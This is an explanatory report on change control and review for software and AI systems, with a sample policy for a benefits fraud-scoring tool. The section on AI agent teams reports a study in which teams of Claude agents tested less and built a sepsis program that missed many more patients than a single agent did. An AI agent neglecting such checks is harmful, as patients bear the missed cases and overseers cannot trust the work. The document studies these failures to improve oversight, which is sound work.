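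DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends having colleagues review changes during development and adding automated checks. That is reasonable for ordinary software, where a failure usually means an outage or an urgent repair. But if a change to a benefits tool caused it to flag an additional 980 honest people, all of DORA's measures would still count the change as successful as long as the tool ran without faults.

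### What do code reviewers find?

Colleagues who review code before release mostly find problems other than bugs. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), Mäntylä and Lassenius sorted the problems that reviewers found in company and student projects. About 75% did not visibly affect what the software did, but made the code harder to understand or modify. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford reported in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015) that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect. That title overstates the case, since 15% of a large company's comments is still a lot of possible defects, and clearer code may prevent later ones.

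To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need code with known faults. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security holes. None found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real holes also tended to report more false ones.

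The amount of discussion may matter more than whether somebody approved the change. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) compared parts of three open-source projects. It estimated up to two extra defects after release in parts where many changes went unreviewed, and up to five where reviewers took little part. This too is a correlation, and a rushed team may both write worse code and skip the discussion.

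Reading code is even less useful for reviewing changes to settings. A new cut-off is a single line with no coding error to find, and only a test can show how many honest people it would flag.

### When AI writes most of the changes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a Sonar survey of 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Sonar's includes code that people wrote with AI's help.

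Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but that humans remain involved. As of September, AI completed 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. Only 11.9% of requests to merge code were fully autonomous, which means a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1%, people still set the direction, made repeated corrections or rewrote core parts.

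The 88.1% figure is not the share of changes that someone reviewed. An engineer who gives an agent five rounds of instructions is more like the change's author than its reviewer, so separation of duties would still require a second person to approve the result. An autonomous change may get a careful independent review after the agent finishes.

Teams that produce more code with AI have more to review. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, describes an enormous set of edits produced over several days of work with AI, and writes that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. DORA's surveys suggest that releases have become less stable. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% rise in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in release stability and a 1.5% fall in release speed. In the 2025 report, based on nearly 5,000 respondents, AI use was associated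 with faster releases but still with less stability. These are also correlations, though they fit the idea that companies are releasing more code than they can check.

One response is to require a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change. Senior staff know more about how a system can fail, but there are few of them. If 100 developers each submit 10 such changes a week to five senior engineers, each senior engineer receives 200. At 12 minutes per change, approvals would fill a 40-hour week. The rule makes more sense for the few changes that could do serious damage.

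### AI reviewers and Meta's automated risk reviews

AI can also do some of the reviewing. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) compared a model trained to criticise code with people paid to review the same code. The model caught more bugs, and evaluators preferred its critiques to the human ones 63% of the time on mistakes that arose naturally in AI-written code. It also reported problems that didn't exist, though a person working with the model reported fewer of these than the model alone. Today's models are much stronger, so the detection rates are out of date. But because a reviewer can catch every bug by flagging everything, a buyer still needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

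An AI reviewer's usefulness depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 changes, 20 are faulty, and the reviewer catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 16 faulty changes and 98 sound ones.

| | People read all 1,000 changes | People read only what the AI flags |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to read | 1,000 | 114 |
| Hours, at 15 minutes each | 250 | 28.5 |
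| Faulty changes caught, if people recognise 60% | 12 | about 10 |

The AI reviewer saves nearly 90% of the review time but catches about two fewer faulty changes. If people spent the saved hours reading the flagged changes more carefully and recognised 90% of the faulty ones, they would catch about 14. But if the same model wrote the code, the reviewer may make the same mistake that caused the fault, and it could detect far fewer than 80% of the faulty changes. A bug at Anthropic that erased Claude's earlier reasoning passed both human and automated reviews.

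Meta planned to use AI for up to 90% of its product risk assessments, according to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025). Staff had previously debated whether an update could violate privacy, harm children or spread false information. In the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

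Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it audited those decisions, and that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". However, the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta's reply would be a good answer if the sorting worked, but the sorting relies on the product team's description of its own change. A team that doesn't realise its new setting will affect children won't mention them in the questionnaire, and the AI can then classify the change as low-risk without making any error. An audit would need to examine a random sample of the low-risk changes without relying on the team's answers.

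### How review becomes a formality

Like high volume, adding reviewers can make review a formality, because each reviewer may become less careful. If one reviewer working alone catches 60% of faults, two who work independently and just as carefully would catch 84% between them. But if each relaxes because the other will also look, and catches only 35%, together they would catch about 58%. That is slightly less than one careful reviewer would catch alone, even though the record would show two approvals.

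Passing tests have a similar effect. When every automated check passes, a reviewer who has only a vague worry must argue against the evidence, as OpenAI's testers did before the company launched its sycophantic update. The tests may also contain the same mistake as the program. If an agent misunderstands which claims are exempt from a check, and writes both the program and its tests, the faulty program will pass. Asking someone else to write the expected results before the agent starts would avoid this.

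### Teams of AI agents that checked less

The best experimental evidence on shared responsibility comes from AI systems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

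The agents had two conflicting goals. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. The agents therefore had to decide how far to exceed the budget to save lives.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did, missing roughly 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

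Srinivasan and colleagues tried three kinds of review: pairing each coder with a reviewer, having the coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to edit any file, worked much better. So did having the manager write a safety document first, which helped most in combination with a lead.

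To find out why, the researchers recorded whether any agent in a run had tested the finished program on real data, noticed the missed patients and tried to fix the problem. Teams did all three less often. If that explains the gap, a team and a single agent that behaved alike in these three ways should get similar results. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | The same, after adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing |
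|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The adjustment removes most of the lead's benefit but barely reduces the benefit of the document. The lead apparently helped because someone checked the whole program, while the document seems to have helped by making each coder more cautious.

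The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the first column shows causal effects. The second column is less certain because they only observed who tested and fixed things. Another Claude model extracted those observations from the transcripts. It had to quote evidence, but it also had information about how each run had ended, which could have biased its judgement.

The results were also weaker on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. A safety lead alone raised the safety score by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance, compared with 8.5 points for a lead and a document together. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing explained only 16% of the gap between one agent and a team.

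The study applies directly to a company that uses teams of agents to write its software, at least if the agents are Claude models. It applies less clearly to human reviewers. Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffused responsibility from research on people, including experiments on bystanders in emergencies, so it would be surprising if office workers were immune. But the coding agents in the study's basic team couldn't message one another, and their training encourages them to stay within an assigned task, whereas a human reviewer can talk to a colleague and may worry about being blamed.

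The safety lead could also repair anyone's work without asking, which few human reviewers can do. A person with the title but no authority to stop or alter a release might achieve much less. In an organisation with separation of duties, someone else would have to approve the lead's own edits. Naming one person to test the whole system before release is still worth trying, because it takes little effort and an office can easily check whether the test was done.

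### What does waiting cost?

Review saves money if the losses it prevents exceed the cost of reviewers' time and the delay. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and review catches half of those. Each review then prevents, on average, 1% of the loss that a faulty change would cause. In the made-up figures below, a reviewer's time costs £60, a colleague replies within six hours, and a board takes two weeks.

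| Change | Loss if faulty | Cost of each day's delay | Loss that review prevents, on average | Cost of a colleague's review | Cost of a board's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine new feature | £20,000 | £100 | £200 | £85 | £1,460 |
| New cut-off for fraud checks | £1 million | £100 | £10,000 | £85 | £1,460 |
| Repair of a fault that is harming people now | £20,000 | £5,000 | £200 | £1,310 | £70,060 |

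The routine feature justifies the cost of a colleague's review but not a board's. For the new cut-off, even a slow board is worth the extra wait if it prevents at least £1,375 more in expected loss than a colleague would. For the repair, even a six-hour wait costs more than review saves, so the office should handle it as an emergency change.

These results depend heavily on the assumed losses, and both late and faulty security updates can do serious harm. In May 2017, attackers entered the credit agency Equifax through a security hole for which a repair had been available since March, and took data on about 147 million people. Equifax had failed to find the vulnerable system, so slow approval wasn't the cause, but the case shows how much harm two months without a repair can do. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update meant to help detect new attacks. It contained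 a faulty file that passed the company's automated checks and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

CrowdStrike had released the file to customers everywhere at once. Trying it on 1% of machines for an hour first would probably have revealed the crash, and would have delayed protection for most customers only slightly. For urgent technical repairs, a staged rollout is therefore often a better safeguard than a long approval process. It works less well for a change to a benefits cut-off, because the harm takes months to appear.

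Staff who expect a two-week wait may not propose small corrections at all, and the table doesn't include this effect of delay.

### The missing experiment

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned real changes to different kinds of review and tracked the results. A large software company could run one by sending some low-risk changes straight to a staged rollout, some to one colleague, some to an AI reviewer and some to a board, then counting failures, delays and hours spent. If 5% of unreviewed changes fail and review halves that rate, about 900 changes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700 per group. Companies that make thousands of changes a day could collect either number within weeks.

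If the company assigns each change to review or no review after its author has finished, the trial measures only what reviewers catch. People may also work more carefully when they expect a review. To measure that effect, the company would have to assign whole teams in advance and tell them whether their changes will be reviewed.

Leaving high-risk changes unreviewed for the sake of a trial would be wrong. Researchers could instead plant known faults in copies of real proposals and give them to colleagues, boards and AI reviewers. One such fault could be an understated number of false flags from a new cut-off. Some copies should be sound, so that the researchers can also measure false alarms. The trial should count people wrongly flagged or refused as failures, along with crashes, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly and still approve every harmful cut-off.

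## What would an auditor ask for, and what does a workable policy contain?

An auditor of change control mainly checks whether an organisation followed its own procedure, which is easier to establish than whether the procedure prevents harm. The auditor asks for a full list of changes, picks some, and traces each one from the request to the version now running. A workable policy makes this possible by stating in advance which tests each kind of change needs and who can approve it. The policy for the benefits office's tool can fit on one page.

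### Tracing a change

The auditor starts by checking that the list of changes is complete. If the office's request system shows 200 changes for the year but the program that copies files to the live tool made 207 releases, the office has to explain the other seven. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), an industry body's guide to auditing companies that build AI models, recommends this kind of cross-check, using sources such as version control, training records and deployment logs.

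For each sampled change, the auditor looks for an approved request, the exact versions it covered, test results for the new version against the old one, and proof that the release matched the approval. The auditor also compares names and times. If a change went live at 10 a.m. and its approval is dated 4 p.m. that day, someone completed the paperwork afterwards.

The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends tests that don't depend on paperwork. Auditors get a list of every person and automated system that can change a model, then check that someone without permission can't start a retraining run. They introduce artificial faults to see whether an alert reaches the right team, and ask for evidence that staff have practised a rollback. At the benefits office, an auditor could change the cut-off in a monitored test copy and measure how long it takes anyone to notice.

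### What a sample can miss

If 5% of changes lack approval, an auditor who samples 25 changes at random has about a 28% chance (0.95<sup>25</sup>) of picking only approved ones. With a sample of 60, the chance is about 5%.

| Share of changes without approval | Chance that 25 picks miss them all | Chance that 60 picks miss them all | Picks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
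| 1% | 78% | 55% | 299 |
| 5% | 28% | 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% | 29 |

These figures assume a very long list. If 10 of the office's 200 changes lacked approval, a sample of 25 would miss them all about 25% of the time and a sample of 60 about 3% of the time.

A sample of 25 changes with no faults is weak evidence, since it is consistent with a true fault rate as high as 11%. If the auditor finds one unapproved change in 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, so finding out how that change got through is more useful than reporting a failure rate of 4%.

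Random sampling is also as likely to pick a changed comma in a letter as a new cut-off. If only one of the 200 changes was seriously harmful, a sample of 25 has a one in eight chance of including it. The auditor should instead examine every change to a cut-off, data source, permission or model, and sample the rest.

Software can check every listed change for some faults, such as a missing approval or an author who approved their own change. The auditor can then spend more time assessing whether reviewers actually checked the changes, which is harder to automate.

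### Changes that never entered the list

Even an auditor who examines all 200 recorded changes will miss one that nobody recorded. To find it, the auditor has to start from the live system and trace changes back to their records. TIBCO's *CM-3 Configuration Change Control*, a software company's guide to the NIST control, tells administrators to review all changes in the live environment and compare them with documented approvals.

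Fingerprints make this comparison quick. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the code, and with a modern method it is practically impossible to find two different files with the same code. The office stores the fingerprints of the approved model, settings file and letter templates with each approval. Every day, a program calculates the fingerprints of the live files and reports any that differ. This check would reveal that a technician had changed 0.80 to 0.70 in the settings file without telling anyone, and it would have revealed Knight Capital's faulty server.

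A fingerprint mismatch doesn't show who changed the file or whether the change matters. Someone could also lower the cut-off after one check and restore it before the next, so the checks should be frequent and their results stored where the tool's administrators can't edit them. Fingerprints don't work well for a data feed whose contents change every day, though the office can fingerprint the query that fetches the data. For a model on a supplier's servers, the office has to rely on saved test questions.

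An auditor can also check the tool's decision log. If the approved cut-off was 0.80 all year, the log shouldn't contain any flagged claim with a score of 0.74. A search of the year's flags would probably show whether the cut-off had been lowered to 0.70, even for a few days when the fingerprint check wasn't running.

### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

Software suppliers often show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls using criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Criterion CC8.1 in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) covers change management. It requires an organisation to authorise, design, configure, document, test, approve and implement "changes to infrastructure, data, software, and procedures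 to meet its objectives".

The AICPA adds "points of focus" to CC8.1, such as approving a change before implementation, maintaining a baseline and having a process for emergencies. Another covers the configuration parameters that control what software does, which would include a cut-off. CC8.1 therefore fits changes to AI systems fairly well, and better than NIST's CM-3, which lets each organisation choose the types of change it controls. But auditors don't have to assess every point of focus, so a supplier could get a favourable report without anyone examining its cut-offs.

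The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022). The revision stresses separation of duties in testing as well as approval, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*.

Customers should check which type of report they have. A type 1 report covers whether the supplier designed suitable controls. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, and describes the auditor's tests and results. Customers should also read the supplier's commitments to customers, because the "objectives" in CC8.1 depend largely on those commitments. If a hiring-tool vendor promised security and uptime but nothing about fairness, an update that shortlisted fewer women might not count as a failure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises customers to look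 for gaps that matter for their use and to request evidence of AI-specific controls.

The AICPA has proposed new SOC 2 criteria with points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and training data (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the criteria would apply to audits that start on or after 31 December 2027. The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have also launched a separate certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

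ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Clause 8.1 requires them to control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones and act to reduce any harm. Reviewing unintended changes is valuable because many serious changes begin without a request. Cloudflare's doubled feature file would count as one. Organisations must also reassess risks when someone proposes a significant change, but the standard sets no numerical threshold for "significant". A certificate covers an organisation's management system and doesn't establish that a particular model works well, so a customer should check which products and teams the certificate covers.

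### Logs and documents under the AI Act

Under Article 11 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into use, and keep it up to date. The documentation must include the changes the provider planned in advance, relevant changes made during the system's life, and dated and signed test reports. An auditor can compare these records with the change list. If the office developed the tool for its own use, it would normally be the provider.

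Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works. An auditor needs both a change record that shows which cut-off the office approved and a good log that shows how the tool treated each claim.

Article 18 requires providers to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. On a literal reading, a provider might have to keep the record of a change made nine years in for only one more year. The minimum for logs under Article 19 is generally six months. A claimant who appealed after eight months might therefore get the record of the approved cut-off but no log of their own score.

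Ordinary IT rules can set a retention period between these. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CM-3 Configuration Change Control*, for example, requires staff to keep change records for at least 365 days. The benefits office should keep both kinds of record until the time for appeals has passed. Data protection law may limit how long the office can keep details about people it never investigated, so it may need to delete some log entries earlier.

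### A one-page policy for the benefits tool

The policy below is an illustration. It assumes the office receives 10,000 claims a month, flags about 150 a week and has an approved cut-off of 0.80. The validation lead is a statistician outside the claims department, and the director runs the whole office.

| Change | Tests required | Approver | Who is told | Rollback condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
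| Wording of notices | A lawyer checks rights and deadlines; five people outside the office read the letter | Head of claims | Helpline staff | Calls about the letter double in a week |
| Retraining on the same kind of data | New model against the last and first approved models, on the same past claims, with results by group | Validation lead | Investigators | Weekly flags fall outside 100–200, or the first 200 investigations find fewer than 36 frauds |
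| Cut-off within 0.79–0.81 | Forecast of flags from last month's claims | A second trained member of staff | Validation lead, the same day | Weekly flags fall outside 100–200 |
| Cut-off outside that range | Random sample of claims between the old and new values; results by group; staged trial | Director, after the validation lead's written opinion | The public and claimants' groups, a month before a cut or on the day of a rise | The approval sets limits on flags and backlog |
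| New data source | Legal check; checks on fields, counts and distribution; a month's run without acting on results | Validation lead and the data's owner | The supplying department, and claimants through the privacy notice | A serious check fails; return to the last good copy |
| New permission | Attempts at forbidden actions in a test copy | Owner of the system or data it reaches | Security staff | Any action outside the permission; it lapses after 90 days anyway |
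| New model | As for retraining, plus a new cut-off and a month beside the old model without acting on results | Director, after the validation lead's written opinion | Investigators and claimants' groups | As for retraining; the old model stays ready for six months |
| New purpose | New legal assessment, and full validation for that use | Director and governing board | The public and the data regulator, before use starts | Accuracy falls below the approved minimum; stop the new use |

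A change that fits two rows has to meet the requirements of both. If staff disagree about which row applies, they use the stricter one. If approvers can't agree, the director decides in writing. Under a similar rule, Maine State Government's change board passes deadlocks to the chief information officer.

The limits allow for ordinary variation. If nothing is wrong, weekly flags should almost always stay between 100 and 200. About 49 of 200 investigations normally find fraud, and chance alone would result in fewer than 36 finding it only about 1% of the time.

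The policy is stricter about small changes to the cut-off than Virginia Tech's rule, which requires no separate approval for routine changes. Involving a second person is worthwhile because even a small change affects people who can't see it. The director should also review the range every year, as Maine does with its list of pre-approved changes.

### One completed record

This made-up record covers a retraining that also required a small change to the cut-off.

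| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | No. 41, 2 March, from a claims analyst: retrain on claims closed in the past 12 months |
| Reason and success measure | Household sizes have shifted; the new model should find at least as many frauds with about the same number of flags |
| Baseline | Model 6, cut-off 0.80 |
| Tests on 10,000 past claims | Model 6 at 0.80: 650 flags, 160 correct. Model 7 at 0.80: 715 flags, 166 correct. Model 7 at 0.81: 652 flags, 161 correct |
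| Review | 12 March. A second statistician reran the tests and objected to the 65 extra flags at 0.80. The analyst proposed 0.81 instead |
| Approval | 16 March, by the validation lead: model 7 at 0.81, with a monthly report on flags by household size |
| Release | 19 March, by the technician on duty. Live fingerprints matched the approved ones: model 7d03…c8, settings 4be2…91 |
| People told | Investigators, 17 March |
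| Monitoring | 131 to 168 flags a week for 12 weeks; the first 200 investigations found 52 frauds |
| Closure | 6 July. The new baseline is model 7 at 0.81, with a permitted range of 0.80–0.82 |

The test results show that model 7 performed about as well as model 6 on past claims, which was all the request required. They don't show that it is better, since one extra correct flag could easily be due to chance. The permitted range moved because model 7 gives slightly higher scores, and at 0.79 it would have flagged many more people than model 6 did.

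An auditor could check most of this record quickly. The stored fingerprints should match the daily log from 19 March, and no claim with a score of 0.805 should have received a flag after that date. If one did, the old cut-off was probably still in use somewhere.

### Choices people could dispute

A claimants' group could reasonably object to any range within which staff can lower the cut-off themselves. If flags rise at a steady percentage rate as the cut-off falls from 0.80 to 0.70, lowering it to 0.79 would add about 60 investigations a month, or roughly 750 a year. A range of 0.75–0.85 would allow nearly 390 more a month. Some range is still useful, because staff may need to make small corrections without waiting a month for a full review. The office could require the director's approval if the cut-off stays at the bottom of the range for more than three months.

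People could also question the validation lead's independence. This person works outside the claims department but could still face pressure from the director, who may have promised ministers savings from reducing fraud. An outside statistician would face less pressure but know less about the claims. At a minimum, the head of claims shouldn't control the validation lead's pay or contract, and a director who overrules a written opinion should have to record the reasons.

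Change policies differ in how they handle emergencies. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Manage Changes* requires staff to log, assess and authorise even emergency changes before making them. Maine convenes an emergency board with members chosen for the particular problem. The Cloud Security Alliance allows staff to get approval after the change in true emergencies.

At the benefits office, the technician on duty, acting alone, could switch off the tool or roll it back, but would need a second person's agreement for anything else. Switching the tool off over a weekend does limited harm, because the office can score the waiting claims on Monday. The auditor should examine every emergency change and check it against incident reports, since a change with no matching incident may have been labelled an emergency to avoid review.

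Separating duties is hardest for small organisations, which may not have a spare reviewer. An office with one technician and one manager can still do it if the manager approves changes and has no access to edit the tool, but both may lack the skills to judge a validation test. If the office makes 60 changes a year and 8 of them need a statistician for a day each, it could borrow one from a university or a larger agency for eight days. Two small offices could also review each other's changes, though each might go easy on the other to get the same treatment.

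The AICPA lets managers adapt its points of focus to their circumstances, so an auditor might accept a check of minor changes after they take effect. The manager could read a weekly log that the technician can't edit. A bad change could stay in effect until the manager read the log, which is tolerable for most edits to a letter. If the office can't find anyone to check a new cut-off, it should keep the old one.
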